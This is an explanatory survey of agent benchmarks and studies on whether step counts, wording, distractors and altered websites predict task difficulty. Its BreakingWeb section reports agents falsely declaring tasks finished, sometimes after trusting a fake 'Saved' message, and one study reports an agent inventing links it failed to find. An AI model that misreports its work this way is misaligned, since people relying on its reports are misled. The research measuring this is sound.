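### What this means for tiers based on counts

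A scale based on steps or tools would put both versions of the travel task in the same tier, although models are far more likely to fail the indirect one. It could also rank tasks in the wrong order. Most mixed tasks should need more calls than most parallel tasks, which would put them in a higher tier, but Claude-4 did much better on the mixed tasks (0.710) than on parallel tasks with indirect wording (0.445).

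Counts of steps and tools can still be useful for comparing tasks with similar wording. MCP-Bench, for example, rewrote all its tasks to leave out the names of the tools and the steps, so its one-server and three-server tasks should be about equally vague. If a benchmark doesn't control for wording, its longer tasks may also be worded more vaguely, which would explain part of the drop in scores between tiers.

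Wording is harder to grade. TRAJECT-Bench labels requests only as plain or indirect, and an indirect request for a ten-tool task can leave out one tool's name or all ten. Longer tasks give the writer more to leave out, so indirect wording probably adds more difficulty to them than to short ones.

### A rerun with live tool search

TRAJECT-Bench is limited as a test of agents because the models are from 2025, language models wrote the requests, and in most of the tests the model predicts all its calls at once instead of acting on results. TRAJECT-Bench also reports results for some agents that work in a loop, and wording still affected their scores. When Claude-4 could search for tools again at every turn, it scored 0.933 on plain requests and 0.472 on indirect ones. Three other agent designs, tested on travel tasks, all scored below 0.5 on indirect requests.

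*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reran the indirect parallel tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.5, in a more realistic setting. The agent sees no tools at first and has to find them with a search function. If it calls a tool from the stored solution with the right parameters, it gets the stored result. Any other call, even a sensible alternative, returns a failure message with an instruction to reconsider.

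Across 720 runs, the agent found 75.2% of the needed tools and called 68.0%, and it made 66.0% of the stored calls correctly. Most of the loss therefore came from not finding the tools, and very little from wrong parameters. This fits the earlier finding that indirect wording mainly hurts the choice of tools.

GPT-5.5's final answer was correct in 68.1% of runs, compared with 51.7% for Claude-4 in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had to search for its tools but could try again after a failure. The study has no runs with plain wording, so it doesn't show how much indirect wording lowers GPT-5.5's accuracy. The results also suggest that the stored solutions are too narrow. GPT-5.5 made 66.0% of the stored calls correctly, but that figure would be at least 68.1% if every accepted answer had required all the stored calls.

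The study mainly tested whether an agent improves when it can read short lessons drawn from its earlier tasks. With lessons from both successes and failures, the share of needed tools it found rose to 81.1% and accuracy rose to 73.2%. The lessons seem to have helped mainly by changing how the agent searched. In one task, a teacher wanted a fact about the number 42, some links about diversity, and a quotable definition of "excellent". Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary, and invented the links. When it had lessons, it searched for each item separately and found tools for all three.

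The difference was larger on a task that needed ten pieces of evidence. Without lessons, the agent searched once and chose tools that covered 20% of the request. With lessons from failures, it covered 80% in ten turns, and with lessons from successes it covered 80% in five. None of these runs produced a fully correct answer.

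## ACE-Bench, ToolMATH and execution tests: varying length on its own

In most benchmarks, long tasks differ from short ones in other ways too. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-Bench, where phone-company tasks took 59.6 steps on average, compared with about 25 for airline tasks and 27 for shop tasks. Three models scored 34–49% on the phone tasks and 74–79% on the shop tasks. The extra steps may not explain the lower scores, because phone support is also a different job from handling shop orders. Several researchers have therefore built artificial tasks that they can lengthen without changing much else.

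### Filling the gaps in a schedule

AgentCE-Bench, which its paper also calls ACE-Bench, gives the agent a grid of 35 slots, such as a course timetable with five days and seven periods. Most slots are already full, and the agent has to fill each of the rest from 25 candidates. Every empty slot has its own rules, such as a maximum price, and some rules apply to the whole grid, such as a maximum total price. Only one combination of choices satisfies all the rules.

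The number of slots to fill, H, sets the length of the task. The decoy budget, B, is the number of misleading candidates, which satisfy the rules for their own slot but break a rule for the whole grid. The paper describes H as running from 1 to 17 and B from 0 to 10, although its main test goes up to 21 for H and 25 for B.

An invented instance has two empty course slots and a remaining budget of 800. The course in slot 1 must have a difficulty of at most 4 and cost at most 460. The course in slot 2 must have at least 3 credits.

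| Slot | Course | Difficulty | Credits | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 380 | Correct |
| 1 | B | 2 | 3 | 520 | Too expensive for the slot |
| 1 | C | 2 | 4 | 450 | Decoy |
| 2 | D | 3 | 4 | 410 | Correct |
| 2 | E | 1 | 2 | 300 | Too few credits for the slot |

Here H is 2 and B is 1. The agent can reject options B and E from the slot rules alone. Option C looks fine while slot 2 is empty, but C and D together cost 860. The tool that checks the whole grid returns only yes or no, so the agent has to work out that its first choice was the mistake and swap C for A. Adding a third slot with no decoys would add lookups of the same kind. Adding another decoy to slot 1 would make that choice harder without changing the number of slots.

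The paper's example has five empty slots and 15 decoys, with seven decoys in one slot and five, two and one in three others. This gives 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations that satisfy every slot rule, and only one is correct. The same 15 decoys would give 16 combinations if they were all in one slot, but 32,768 if they were spread across 15 slots. A larger H lets the same decoys spread across more slots and so allows more combinations, which means the two settings are fully independent only when B is zero.

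Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on 324 tasks, one for each combination of six values of H and nine of B in each of six subject areas. With no decoys (B = 0), the number of steps the agents took rose roughly in line with H. This confirms that H controls length, but it doesn't show that length lowers success. With H fixed at 15, success fell as B rose from 0 to 25. Across all combinations, the stronger models did worse as H or B rose, while the weakest scored near zero almost everywhere. Each model attempted only six tasks per combination, so small differences between neighbouring combinations mean little.

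All the models attempted the same tasks, but they took very different numbers of steps:

| Model | Average steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 284 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 134 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 175 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 234 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 454 | 57.1% |

The number of steps a model takes is a poor measure of difficulty here. MiniMax M2.1 took more than three times as many steps as Qwen3.5-9B, but its solve rate was only 11 points higher.

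In another test, Yang and colleagues made 10% or 30% of tool calls fail at random. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse, especially on tasks with many slots and decoys. This result fits the basic argument for counting steps, though the test used only course timetables and had one task per combination.

### Hops and similar tools in ToolMATH

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems with written solutions. A language model turned the solution steps into small Python functions, such as one that lists the common divisors of two numbers. The agent sees each function's name, description and inputs, but not its code. The benchmark has 7,699 problems and 12,369 functions.

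ToolMATH measures length in logical hops, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Steps that could run in parallel share a hop. The travel-budget task has about three hops: get the staff list, look up the expenses and limits, and compare them. Increasing the staff from three people to twenty adds 17 calls without adding hops.

A language model also assigns the hops, and some counts may be too low. The model is instructed to check only whether a new step needs the output of the group it would join. Read literally, this allows the last step of a three-step chain to be grouped with the first if it uses only the middle step's output.

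The distractors are 5, 10, 20 or 50 functions taken from other problems, at five levels of similarity:

- Level 1: random functions from other branches of mathematics.
- Level 2: random functions from the whole collection.
- Level 3: random functions from the same branch as the problem.
- Level 4: the functions whose names and descriptions are closest in meaning to the right ones.
- Level 5: the functions that share the most keywords with the right ones, with closeness in meaning as a tie-breaker.

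The next table shows the percentage of problems solved, with each distractor row averaged over the four distractor counts. It leaves out the shortest and longest problems because, judging from the published percentages, only about 5 had one hop, 15 had seven hops and 7 had eight or more.

| Model and tools | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, right tools only | 88 | 82 | 83 | 72 | 60 |
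| GPT-4o-mini, level 1 distractors | 91 | 85 | 81 | 70 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, level 5 distractors | 89 | 82 | 80 | 67 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, right tools only | 84 | 82 | 78 | 68 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, level 1 distractors | 85 | 82 | 75 | 66 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, level 5 distractors | 87 | 81 | 73 | 64 | 59 |
| Llama 3-8B, right tools only | 61 | 45 | 39 | 21 | 15 |
| Llama 3-8B, level 1 distractors | 60 | 44 | 35 | 24 | 11 |
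| Llama 3-8B, level 5 distractors | 60 | 43 | 36 | 21 | 16 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that hops are the main source of difficulty and that similar distractors amplify the loss. The results support the claim about hops, since accuracy with only the right tools fell by 28 to 46 points between two hops and six. The claim about distractors is doubtful, because going from level 1 to level 5 never changed a score by more than five points, and at six hops Qwen and Llama did better with the more similar distractors.

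Adding distractors did not reliably lower accuracy. When Choi and colleagues removed the right tools, Llama solved 9% of four-hop problems with five level 1 distractors and 34% with fifty. The larger set probably contained other functions that could do the job.

The number of hops also doesn't measure length alone, because problems with more hops may involve harder mathematics. Without tools, GPT-4o-mini solved 88% of two-hop problems and 45% of six-hop problems. On problems with up to five hops, having the right tools changed its score by at most four points.

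ToolMATH also has a set of 329 harder problems, with functions written by people. When Qwen had the right tools and planned first, it solved 60%, 62%, 54% and 59% of the problems with three, four, five and six hops. Without tools, it solved 12% to 29%. So extra hops made little difference where the tools clearly mattered. But the set includes only problems for which the automatically written functions had not led to a valid solution, so its short problems may be unusually hard.

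The main set is too easy for stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-4.6 solved 98% to 99% of the problems, whether they had the right tools or only distractors. Even with the right tools, GPT-5 used one on only 4% of problems, so its score barely measures how well it handles long chains of calls.

### Similar items on simulated websites

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined distractors and length in a more realistic setting. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, including a shop, a calendar and a housing site. The distractors are items rather than tools. If the task is to buy a bag from a particular seller, a distractor might have the same title, price and category in the search results but come from a different seller. The agent can find this out only by opening the item's page.

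Chung and colleagues score exploration separately from the final action. Exploration succeeds if the right item is the last one the agent opens before it acts. The tasks with no distractors name the item directly, so the fair comparison starts at one distractor.

| Agent | 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 3 distractors | Share lost from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 9% |
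| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% | 34% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% | 49% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% | 31% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 26% |

The two strongest agents kept about 90% of their success, while the others lost between a quarter and a half. Similar items therefore reduced success much more here than similar tools did in ToolMATH, probably because a similar function may still work, while a bag from the wrong seller is always wrong. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 may be partly due to its setup, which gave it a list of the buttons and links on each page as well as the screenshot.

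The results for length are less consistent. Chung and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of steps in the reference trajectory, from one to ten. Success was generally lower on longer tasks, but it did not fall steadily. Qwen3.5 scored 72% on one-step tasks, 83% at three steps, 51% at seven, 68% at nine and 45% at ten. Claude scored 85% at six steps and 95% at nine.

Tasks with more distractors also tend to be longer in this benchmark. When a task involves comparing items, the reference trajectory opens as many as two distractors before the right item. The study reports the effects of length and distractors separately but doesn't compare tasks of different lengths that have the same number of distractors.

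The kind of step seems to matter more than the number of steps. Five of the six agents did better on tasks that needed a search or a filter than on tasks they could solve from the list already shown. Qwen3.5 scored 90% on the search and filter tasks and 70% on the list tasks, but only 59% when it had to open individual items' pages to find the answer.

### A running total with nothing to plan

In all of these tests, the agent still has to decide what to do next. Sinha and colleagues removed that decision to see whether length alone causes failures. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then received words from the dictionary, turn by turn, and had to keep a running total of their numbers. For example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

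The model is given the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out the steps. A step counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if an earlier mistake made that total wrong.

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would take 69 steps to reach that point. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when these were separate tasks. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

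Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the run went on, possibly because the context got longer or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled how many answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at step 100.

When the whole history was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, so a long context by itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, even the largest. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

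By contrast, Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were about as accurate at step 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training with rewards for correct answers may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn afresh.

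Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck earlier totals helped some at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and some made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that works because a running total needs only the last figure. It would not work for a task in which step 40 depends on something from step 3.

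Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed when they had to add more than six numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list each reasoning model could add with at least 80% accuracy, which was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540, yet both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps. These are 2025 models, and current ones may well handle longer lists.

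How the steps are divided into turns also affects difficulty, and the best division varies by model. With the total number of additions fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when it had many turns with few words in each. Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn, and did badly in between.

Some evidence suggests that agents also get stuck on their own errors in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published notes on failed runs and found that the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household tasks). These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step was a mistake.

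### How well p^n fits

The p^n model is usually right that longer tasks fail more often, but it underestimates the drop in success in some tests and overestimates it in others. On the running total, models without reasoning fail sooner than the formula predicts from their first-step accuracy, because p falls during the run. But in *APIFlow-Bench*, agents did much better on long chains than the formula predicted.

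In ToolMATH, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B both did better than the formula predicts on four-hop problems and worse on six-hop ones. From GPT-4o-mini's 88% on two-hop problems, the formula predicts 77% at four hops and 68% at six, but the model scored 83% and 60%. From Qwen 2.5-7B's 84%, it predicts 71% and 59%, but the model scored 78% and 47%. Harder mathematics in the six-hop problems could explain the lower-than-predicted scores there just as well as length could.

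The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. In ACE-Bench, an agent can empty a slot and try another candidate, so an agent that notices its mistakes can still succeed after making many, as long as it doesn't run out of checks or reach the 600-step limit.

Artificial tasks make these comparisons possible by leaving out much of ordinary work. The running total has only one sensible plan, while a real task can have several, each with a different number of steps. The requests are also explicit, unlike the indirect ones in TRAJECT-Bench. WebStep's pages never load slowly or change between visits. ACE-Bench covers six subjects, from meal plans to computer parts, but all of them use the same kind of grid and rules. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 69% and 80% on every subject, but these scores are weak evidence of how it would do on work with a different structure.

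The running total is also limited as a test of agents because an agent that can run code could add 2,000 numbers with one short script, without keeping the total itself. Sinha and colleagues argue that improving on the test is necessary, though not sufficient, for long real-world tasks. However, the test is more relevant to work that is hard to hand over to a program, such as reading 2,000 customer complaints and tracking which problems are still unsolved.

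## BreakingWeb: tiers by expected steps, and the same task on an altered website

Some benchmarks for web and phone agents include problems that artificial tasks leave out, such as a page that confirms a save when nothing was saved. One of them, BreakingWeb, sorts tasks into five difficulty tiers based partly on the expected number of steps. It also tested each task on an altered copy of the website, keeping the request and the tier the same.

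### Step counts on phones and websites

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRATEBench, a set of 187 phone tasks in 35 apps. For each task, annotators worked out the best route and counted its steps, c. The agent gets at most 2c + 1 steps, so if the best route takes ten steps, the limit is 21.

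CRATEBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. Harder tasks generally have longer routes, but the paper gives no cut-offs, and some labels are surprising. Searching for a room in Berlin and choosing the date, room type and number of guests is labelled easy, while creating a contact with a name, phone number and email address is labelled hard.

The step limit matters because agents often take longer routes than people. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) completed by hand 794 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. They averaged 7.9 steps per task. An agent that chose one action at a time averaged 15.0 steps, and an agent that wrote a full plan first averaged 20.2. CRATEBench's rule would allow about 17 steps for an average WebArena task, so it would probably cut off many of the second agent's runs.

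Results on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, show why the number of steps is only part of what makes a web task difficult. Most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. They had trouble with numbers and dates, explored too little and relied too much on keyword searches. Finding a flight under $300 takes about as many steps as finding any flight, but it adds a condition that the agent can get wrong.

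### Floor effects

Eight agents attempted CRATEBench, and they generally did worse on longer tasks. But UI-TARS and OSAtlas did slightly better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that both agents had already reached their limit on the medium tasks.

This is a floor effect. When an agent fails nearly every task in one tier, its score has almost no room to fall in the next harder tier, and chance can easily reverse the order. Suppose an agent completes medium tasks 4% of the time and hard tasks 2% of the time, and each tier has 60 tasks. It would average 2.4 successes on medium tasks and 1.2 on hard ones, but in about one in six tests it would do better on the hard tasks.

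Grading mistakes can also raise the floor above zero. On CRATEBench, a language model judged whether each run had succeeded. Its error rates on 62 runs that people also marked imply that it accepted 8 of the 38 failed runs. If it made that mistake equally often in every tier, an agent that failed every task would still score about 21% in each.

### BreakingWeb's five tiers

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on seven simulated websites for email, shopping, social media, share trading, travel, online courses and health care. The agent can take any route, and it passes if the website's database ends up with all the required changes and no forbidden ones.

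Each task has an estimated number of steps and an estimated time, both set when the task was designed. The tiers depend on these estimates, on how many collections of records the task changes, and on the form of the goal. A collection holds one type of record, such as emails or orders.

| Tier | Tasks | Median estimated steps | Median estimated time | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79 | 10 | 3 min | One action on one collection |
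| Medium | 118 | 15 | 4 min | A series of edits to one or two collections |
| Hard | 132 | 22 | 6 min | Several collections, with a change to every item in some group |
| Expert | 98 | 30 | 7 min | Several collections, plus a total, ranking or filtered list to work out |
| Frontier | 92 | 45 | 9 min | Three or more required changes across collections, with nearby records to leave alone |

Tasks that require changing every item in a group can be hard because missing one item fails the whole task. If an agent is asked to mark five unread invoices as read and marks only four, it earns partial credit but doesn't pass.

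Like GAIA's levels, these tiers mix length with other causes of difficulty. Yin and colleagues report pass rates by website and by type of alteration. They don't report pass rates by tier for either agents or people, but their public data include the tier of every run, so other researchers could calculate those rates.

### What the 40-action limit says about the estimates

Every run had a limit of 40 actions, although the median estimate for a frontier task is 45 steps. The limit stopped only 27 of the six main agents' 3,114 runs on the normal websites, or 0.9%. It would have stopped at least 276, or 9%, if the agents had needed as many actions as estimated.

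One likely reason is that the step estimates are too high. One easy task, estimated at ten steps, is to find the cheapest item in a shop's electronics section and add it to the cart. In an example from the paper, the agent already has the section sorted by price at step 3 and only has to press "Add to cart" and report that it is done. The time estimates also look too high. People took a median of 76 seconds on a sample with equal numbers of tasks from all five tiers, while even the easy tier has a median estimate of three minutes.

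Another reason is that agents often stop too soon, as some did on Toolathlon, so a short run doesn't mean a short task. Runs also had a time limit of 10 to 20 minutes, which may have stopped some slower agents before they reached 40 actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of almost 12 minutes per run.

Giving an agent more actions did little to help. Yin and colleagues took 36 failed runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the limit and repeated them with up to 60 actions and more time. Opus used more than 40 actions in 31 of the new runs but still failed 28 of the 36, so a high step count in these runs was mostly a sign that the agent was struggling.

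Tiers depend only on the order of the tasks, so estimates that are too high can still work, but the results by website give some reason to doubt the order. The email tasks have the highest average estimate, at 39 steps, yet on the altered websites every agent did worst on the social media tasks, which average 29. Many of the social media tasks had misleading posts added, which the estimates don't account for.

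### The same tasks, sorted by decisions

In *SO-Arena*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted 237 of BreakingWeb's tasks into new tiers, partly by counting the decisions on each task's reference route, such as which record to open or what to type. Replaying the route confirms that it completes the task. SO-Arena mainly tests fast models that choose from a list of options without reasoning first.

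To count as hard, a task must have at least five decisions, or at least three choices of an item that the request doesn't name. It must also include something demanding, such as recalling a value from an earlier page or choosing from more than 60 options. The medium tasks average 2.6 decisions and the hard ones 9.7.

All 21 models did worse on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. These are the results for five of them:

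| Model | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 48% |
| GLiDE | 81% | 49% |
| StartLux Instant | 39% | 31% |
| Laya | 6% | 2% |

The extra decisions could explain the whole drop for the first three models. A model's score on a task is the share of decisions it gets right before its first mistake, so an early mistake lowers the score more on a long task. A model that got each decision right with probability 0.86 would score about 77% on a medium task of average length and 49% on a hard task of average length. These scores are close to the actual ones, even though the hard tasks were also designed to contain more demanding decisions.

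The calculation doesn't work for StartLux Instant, which scored 31% on the hard tasks when its medium score predicted about 13%. Its mistakes may be concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly over all decisions.

Laya's scores show the floor effect. Laya lost only four points between the tiers, compared with 23 for GPT-6 Sol, because it scored only six points on the medium tier. Laya lost two-thirds of its medium score, while Sol lost less than a third.

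### One task on two websites

In BreakingWeb's main experiment, each agent attempts every task once on the normal website and once on an altered copy. The request and the test for success stay the same. The alterations include temporary server errors, slow responses, hidden buttons and decoy items. Each alteration must leave a sign the agent can detect, and a competent user must be able to get around it with a limited number of extra actions.

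Six agents read each page as text. People attempted a sample of 140 tasks and repeated each one immediately after the website was reset.

| | Normal website | Altered website | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
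| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| Average of the six agents | 55.8% | 32.9% | 22.9 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |

On the altered website, the agents failed an average of 49% of the tasks they had completed on the normal one. Some of those failures are due to chance, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time on the same website. The 22.9-point drop is a better measure of the effect, since lucky and unlucky runs should roughly cancel out. In three repeated tests on a sample of 140 tasks, Opus and Sonnet each lost about 27 points.

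The human figures are less certain. Four people did the main recordings, and a different person attempted each version of a task. Their first-attempt pass rates on the normal websites ranged from 60% to 89%. With only 140 tasks, the true drop in the first-attempt pass rate on the altered websites could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. People's pass rates probably drop less than agents' do, but how much less is unclear.

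A small drop in points can also be misleading when the original score is low. A version of GPT-5.4 that saw only screenshots fell 4.6 points, from 10.2% to 5.6%, but that was 45% of its original score, a larger share than Gemini 3.1 Pro lost.

### The false "saved" message

The most damaging common alteration is a false report of success. Normally, when an agent presses "Add to cart", the browser sends a request to the server, the server adds the item, and the page confirms it. In the altered version, software between the browser and the server intercepts the request and sends back a reply that looks like a success. The page may show a green "Saved" banner, but the cart is still empty.

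The agent can find this out by opening the cart. The software intercepts only a set number of requests, so the agent can succeed by trying again. In one version of the electronics task, the software ignores the first two attempts to add an item and lets the third through.

The altered website showed false reports of success in 504 of the six agents' runs, and 70% of those runs failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item. It submitted the return, saw the false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order. It passed the same task on the normal website.

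Yin and colleagues also compared groups of tasks that were altered in different ways. The pass rate fell by 51.5 points where the only change was a request that failed without warning, and by 4.8 points where the only change was added decoys. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different tasks, but the difference is very large.

### Declaring a task finished too soon

In 75% of the six agents' classified failures on the altered websites, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, it made the required changes but also changed something it should have left alone. In the remaining 7%, it got stuck, usually by repeating the same action.

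The 75% figure leaves out 250 failed runs that didn't fit any category, most of which ended without the agent declaring the task finished. Including them lowers the share to 66%. The figure also doesn't measure what the alterations caused. About 60% of the failures were on tasks the same agent had failed on the normal website, and Yin and colleagues don't report how those earlier runs failed.

On altered websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Anyone who relies on an agent's own report should therefore check the result separately.

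### How much of the drop could come from extra steps?

Getting around an alteration takes extra actions, so the altered tasks are longer as well as different. After a false confirmation, for example, the agent has to open the cart, go back and press the button again. Two false confirmations add about six actions to a short task.

In the human recordings, the median number of browser events, such as clicks and key presses, on first attempts rose from 37 on the normal websites to 47 on the altered ones. This 27% increase is a rough estimate of how much longer the altered tasks are. Under the p^n model, a task that is 27% longer has a success rate of s^1.27, where s is the original rate. Applied to each of the six agents, this formula predicts an average drop of about 8 points, roughly a third of the actual 22.9. The altered tasks would need to be about 90% longer to explain the whole drop.

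This is only an approximation, because browser events aren't the same as agent actions, and some alterations add far more work than others. But the way the agents failed also suggests that length wasn't the main cause. Gemini declared the return finished at step 5, before it had started any of the extra steps.

Alterations that mainly require the agent to check its work lowered the average pass rate by 33 points, while those that mainly require it to wait or try again lowered it by 10, although only about 25 tasks were of the second kind. Both kinds can add steps, but an agent is more likely to notice an error message or a slow page than a false confirmation.

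Yin and colleagues also varied the number of false confirmations from zero to three. The pass rate of all three agents they tested fell with each added confirmation. Each one made the task longer and gave the agent another chance to believe a false message, so the test can't separate the two effects.

A task keeps its original tier when its website is altered, so BreakingWeb's tiers don't measure the difficulty the alteration causes, just as step counts don't measure the effect of indirect wording.

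## Coding agents: what an agent's own step count reveals

BreakingWeb estimated each task's steps before testing any agent, but coding benchmarks often have no such estimate. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, contains 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is fixed. The benchmark includes the developers' fix for each bug but not the steps they took to reach it, so researchers who want a step count take it from the agents' runs.

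These observed counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a long run can mean that the task is long, that the agent is thorough, or that the agent is not making progress.

### Two comparisons, two answers

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, which combined 14 models with eight scaffolds. Each agent attempted all or most of the 500 tasks. The study compared successful and failed runs in two ways.

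In the first comparison, between runs by the same agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for all 19 agents. The gap ranged from 14.0% for GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold to 111.9% for a much weaker model in the SWE-agent scaffold. Majgaonkar and colleagues had earlier found gaps of 12.6% to 82.5%.

The second comparison keeps the task fixed. Excluding the 29 tasks that every agent solved and the 55 that no agent solved leaves 416 tasks with both successes and failures. On these, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

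Both results can be true at once, as an invented example with two agents and four tasks shows:

| Task | Thorough agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| B | 40 steps, solved | 30 steps, failed |
| C | 50 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed |
| D (hardest) | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

The thorough agent's failed run took 60 steps, while its successful runs averaged 40. The hasty agent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, and its one success took 20. So each agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones. But only tasks B and C have both a success and a failure, and on each the successful run is ten steps longer.

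Both agents take more steps on harder tasks and fail them more often, so each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones. When runs are compared on the same task, the successful ones are longer because the thorough agent takes more steps on every task and succeeds more often.

The real data show something like both patterns. All 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, although the rank correlations were weak to moderate (−0.13 to −0.57). The more successful agents also tended to read more code before their first edit and to spend more of their steps on testing, which would lengthen their runs on any task. Claude 3 Opus, which solved the fewest tasks, started editing immediately, while Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9.

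### What neither comparison controls for

Comparing one agent's successes and failures controls for the model and scaffold but not for task difficulty, and comparing different agents on one task does the reverse. Neither comparison shows whether a particular agent would do better on a particular task if it took more steps. That requires running the same agent on the same task many times, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

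Studies of repeated runs have mostly counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, rather than steps. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which used four runs per problem, the most expensive runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and agents in the expensive runs tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times between runs of the same task and also found large variation in its own experiments. When the same agent repeats the same task, much of the extra length may be wasted effort. Because runs vary so much, a single run is also a poor measure of a task's length.

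Two runs of nearly the same length can differ widely in how the agent works and whether it succeeds. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 used the same scaffold on a SWE-bench task that needs a one-line fix to the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet solved it in 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 failed after 36 actions, having made 28 syntax errors and never run the project's tests.

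### How failing changes the length of a run

Failed runs can be long because an agent often keeps working after it has gone wrong, not only because the task is hard. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The median failed run had 27 steps, but the decisive mistake typically came at step 7, so about three-quarters of a typical failed run came after that mistake.

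Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the agent lost its last real chance to recover. In another 24%, the agent noticed a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing for a median of 21 more steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. GPT-5 then wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first warning at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. Until then, the log appeared to show normal progress.

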